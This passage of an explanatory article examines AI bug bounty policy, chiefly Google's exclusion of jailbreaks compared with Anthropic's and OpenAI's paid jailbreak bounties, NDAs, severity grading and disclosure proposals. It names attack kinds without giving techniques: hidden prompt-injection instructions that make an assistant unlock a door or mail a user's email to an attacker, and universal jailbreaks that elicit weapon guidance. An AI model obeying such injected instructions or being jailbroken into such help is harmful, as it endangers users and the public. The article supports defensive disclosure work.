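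The Brennan Center reached a similar conclusion about the election accord. It proposed that signers of any future accord on AI and elections pay into a common fund for independent audits, with experts from universities and civil society supervising the auditors.

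## Is a bounty that leaves out jailbreaks enough?

Google has excluded jailbreaks from its AI bounty since it first published criteria. In October 2023 it ruled out rewards for "violative, misleading, or factually incorrect content" that people generate in their own session. This exclusion covers someone who talks a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison as well as someone who gets the wrong date for a battle. Google calls both content issues.

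The AI VRP kept the exclusion in 2025. SecurityWeek lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (cases where a model acts against its makers' intentions) as out of scope. "Prompt injections" here must mean direct ones, in which users type the instructions themselves, since indirect prompt injection can still earn a reward. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples: a hidden instruction that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. In 2026 *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, still listed jailbreaks and false answers among the things Google would not pay for.

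### Google's reasons

When Google launched the AI VRP, it said it did not think a bounty was "the right format for addressing content-related issues". It wanted the programme to bring in reports of security flaws and abuse and reward them promptly. It asked people to keep reporting jailbreaks, but through the feedback buttons in its products.

Kotsovinos and Flynn said they preferred the buttons because the buttons record details, such as the model version and the user's context, that Google's safety teams need to work out why a model misbehaved. The remedy is then "long-term, model-wide safety training" rather than a repair to one piece of code. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) quotes two more of Google's reasons: a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and a complete fix may be impossible.

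The details do matter, since a prompt that works on one version of a model may fail on the next. But a bounty form could ask for the model version too, or let the finder attach the flagged conversation.

The point that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session is weaker. It holds for a wrong date and for most rude or silly output, but someone who wants instructions for making a weapon probably means to use the weapon on other people. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks.

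Google's bounties also aren't limited to security flaws. Its Abuse VRP covers fake Maps reviews, which involve misusing a feature rather than breaking into a system. Getting a chatbot to help with a weapon is also misuse of a feature.

### What the feedback buttons lack

Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for their developers. They tried Google's feedback tools. Clicking thumbs-down let them label an answer "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action", but Google did not acknowledge the report or give them a way to track it. Google also has a form for reporting unlawful content, but warns that submitting it "does not guarantee that any action will be taken".

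Neither tool had a place to describe a method. For a serious jailbreak, this is probably worse than the lack of a reply. A researcher who found a technique that gets answers to hundreds of dangerous questions could only flag the answers, and Google would have to work out the technique from the conversation.

Google also pays nothing for feedback. Most users don't need to be paid to flag an answer that offends them, and with enough flags Google can learn which failures are common. But finding a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards can take weeks of skilled work. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market instead of reporting it.

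### Complying on a technicality

In July 2024 Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported the views of Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who had assessed companies' safety work for AI Lab Watch. He thought the fourth commitment was worded so loosely that a company could leave many problems with its models out of a bounty and still arguably keep the promise. On this view Google, Microsoft and Meta had technically kept their promise, but their bounties left out important safety problems such as jailbreaks and getting a model to help with misuse.

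Stein-Perlman was harder on OpenAI, whose bounty excluded issues with its models, "despite that being part of the commitments", as Transformer put it. The distinction seems to be between excluding many model issues and excluding all of them. That is sensible, but hard to find in the commitment's wording, which names no kind of flaw that an existing bounty must cover. Wang and colleagues read OpenAI's bounty differently and gave the company credit for including model issues.

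On a narrow reading of the commitment, Google has a solid defence, and it did more than the minimum. It made its AI products eligible for the bounty and also wrote criteria for attacks specific to AI, such as extracting training data.

Google's defence is weaker if the commitment covers unsafe output as well as security flaws. A jailbreak is surely an "issue", the word in the commitment's title, and it produces the sort of "unsafe behaviors" that the drafters gave as their example for new bounties. Google could reply that it accepts reports of these through its feedback buttons. But the companies promised to "incent" discovery and reporting, and a button that brings no payment, credit or reply gives nobody a reason to go looking for problems. The buttons are therefore not enough to meet the commitment on this reading, which is the only one under which Google would need them.

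### What Anthropic and OpenAI pay for

Anthropic pays for jailbreaks, but only the most serious kind. In August 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised the maximum to $25,000 in May 2025 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). That round tested unreleased filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ended within the month, when Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty covering Claude Opus 4. By 2026 the maximum was $35,000, according to the forum post.

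All these bounties were open only to people Anthropic had invited or approved. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from Anthropic, describes how the company judged entries in one round. Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find one.

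OpenAI has a public bounty and a private one. The public bounty, which OpenAI (2026) launched in March, covers safety problems that are not security flaws and, like Google's, excludes jailbreaks. It pays for reports of problems such as hidden instructions that hijack a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. According to the forum post, only six reports had earned rewards, and the recent average payout was $250.

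The private bounty is for universal jailbreaks that defeat OpenAI's safeguards on biology. In July OpenAI (2026) made the temporary scheme a continuing one and doubled the reward to $50,000. Researchers must apply, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which restricts what they can say about their findings.

Of the seven developers the Future of Life Institute compared in July 2025, only Anthropic had a bounty for jailbreaks. Three others, DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI, had no bounty at all. The table leaves out DeepSeek and Zhipu AI and shows how the other five companies' bounty policies have changed since.

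| Company | July 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks, by application | Up to $35,000 for universal jailbreaks, by application; unpaid public channel for jailbreaks that help with hacking |
| OpenAI | Early access for safety researchers, with no payments announced | $50,000 for universal jailbreaks in biology, by application; public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks |
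| Google | Excludes jailbreaks | Excludes jailbreaks |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws only | Excludes jailbreaks |
| xAI | No bounty | Excludes model issues, which go to an email address |

In mid-2025 Google was doing much the same as most of its rivals. A year later both OpenAI and Anthropic were paying for some jailbreaks, which makes it harder to argue that bounties are the wrong format for them. But they pay only a vetted group, and only for a narrow class of jailbreak. A member of the public who gets a chatbot to write something vile can't expect a reward from any of the five companies.

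### How other AI vendors treat jailbreaks

Exclusions like Google's are common across the industry. In the final version of their study of 264 vendors, Piao, Li and Woods found that the AI flaws vendors most often declared out of scope were jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements a model makes up). The paper's title, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, quotes Google.

In the 2025 version of the study, eight vendors excluded jailbreaks and three accepted them. The sample is small because most vendors never mention jailbreaks, but the contrast with other flaws is clear. Ten vendors accepted prompt injection and four excluded it. Nine accepted model extraction, which threatens a vendor's own intellectual property, and one excluded it.

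Vendors gave various reasons for excluding AI flaws. Some said the behaviour was normal for a language model or had no measurable effect on security. Meta cited problems that nobody could reproduce consistently, and OpenAI cited problems it could not fix directly.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents. Vendors concentrated on technical flaws, but most of the incidents involved unsafe content. This suggests that bounties like Google's miss much of the harm that AI does. The comparison isn't conclusive, because unsafe content need not come from a jailbreak, and the journalists and users who supply the database are more likely to notice a shocking answer than a data leak.

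### Would paying for jailbreaks be enough?

Writing for Stanford CRFM, Shayne Longpre and Ruth Appel summarised the proposals of a 34-author paper that people from Google and many other organisations helped to write. They want companies' bounties to cover safety flaws as well as security flaws. They argue that researchers also need legal protection, a standard way to report flaws and a way to reach every company affected.

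Longpre and Appel ask companies for a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action unless they have evidence that a researcher broke the rules for testing.

Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, against 18% of those that didn't. But Barton-Cooper and Gleve point out that a safe harbour may not clearly apply to jailbreaks when a company excludes them from its security programme. Google's exclusion of jailbreaks may therefore deny researchers legal protection as well as payment. Google told the Brennan Center in January 2025 that it was working towards consistent safe harbour policies, but did not say whether they would cover jailbreaks.

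Under the proposal, anyone reporting a flaw would identify the system, explain how to reproduce the problem and name the policy it violates. For unsafe output, they would also state how often it appears, so that engineers could tell a fluke from a reliable attack. A new coordination centre would pass reports to everyone affected, because a flaw in one model often exists in others. The centre would inform the public after a delay.

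Barton-Cooper and Gleave also criticize the bounties that do pay for jailbreaks. Anthropic's NDA forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them, and OpenAI's covers all prompts and findings. It is unclear whether someone who sells Anthropic a jailbreak that also works on Google's Gemini may then tell Google about it. The companies also grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have an interest in playing down how serious the reported problems are.

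Under the proposal, researchers could publish a general account of a flaw once the company has fixed it or a set period has passed. Grading criteria would be public, and eventually an independent clearinghouse would grade reports and pay rewards from a fund the companies pay into. The proposal is modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has passed reports of software flaws between researchers and companies since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the same centre.

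A reporting channel is also of little use if nobody replies. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but got only an automated response. In December 2026 iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a researcher's claim that Anthropic had not answered emails about ways around its safeguards, one of which still worked. That is one person's account, but Anthropic does more than Google to invite such reports.

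### The case against paying for jailbreaks

One objection to paying for jailbreaks is that there are too many of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. At $25,000 each, a hundred of these would cost $2.5 million, and many might exploit the same weakness. Paying only for the first report of each jailbreak would help, but it is hard to tell whether two differently worded prompts are the same jailbreak.

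Jailbreaks are also hard to grade. In 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that there was no agreed way to describe how severe one is, and proposed a draft five-level scale for those that help with hacking. The US government had reportedly forced the suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak of this kind, days after the model launched. The scale is based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to find and how easy it is to use.

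Anthropic illustrates the difficulty of grading jailbreaks with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. A grader therefore has to know what attackers could do without the model, which is much harder than checking whether a bug gives access to someone else's account.

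There are ways around this. With Anthropic's ten questions, most of the grading is checking whether the model answered, although someone still has to decide whether the answers are detailed enough. Google was also one of the companies that worked with Anthropic on the severity scale, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, so it has already thought about how to rank jailbreaks.

Google's argument about long-term fixes is only partly right. Retraining a model is slow and may not work, but companies also use separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. The lack of a quick fix is also a poor reason not to pay for a report. Under Anthropic's draft, it is grounds for rating a jailbreak as more severe. This makes sense, since a company that knows about the danger can at least watch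 for abuse or restrict a feature.

The most practical objection is that an open bounty would attract too many bad reports. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that AI-generated submissions have forced some companies to suspend their bounties, and Google closed part of its open-source bounty in October 2026 for this reason. A bounty for jailbreaks could attract even more bad reports, because anyone with a chatbot can produce an alarming answer without knowing how to program. The forum post suggests having AI do some of the grading, but Google would still need people to check the reports that looked serious.

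Anthropic keeps its paid bounty invitation-only so that it can respond promptly. Its unpaid channel for reporting hacking jailbreaks is open to anyone and requires no NDA, and researchers may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has opened a paid jailbreak bounty to everyone, which suggests that they take the risk of a flood of reports seriously.

These are good reasons not to pay everyone for every jailbreak. But Google could avoid most of the problems by inviting experienced researchers and paying only for techniques that get answers to a fixed list of dangerous questions. It already holds invitation-only events for people who test its AI products, and none of its stated reasons explains why it could not do the same for the most dangerous jailbreaks.
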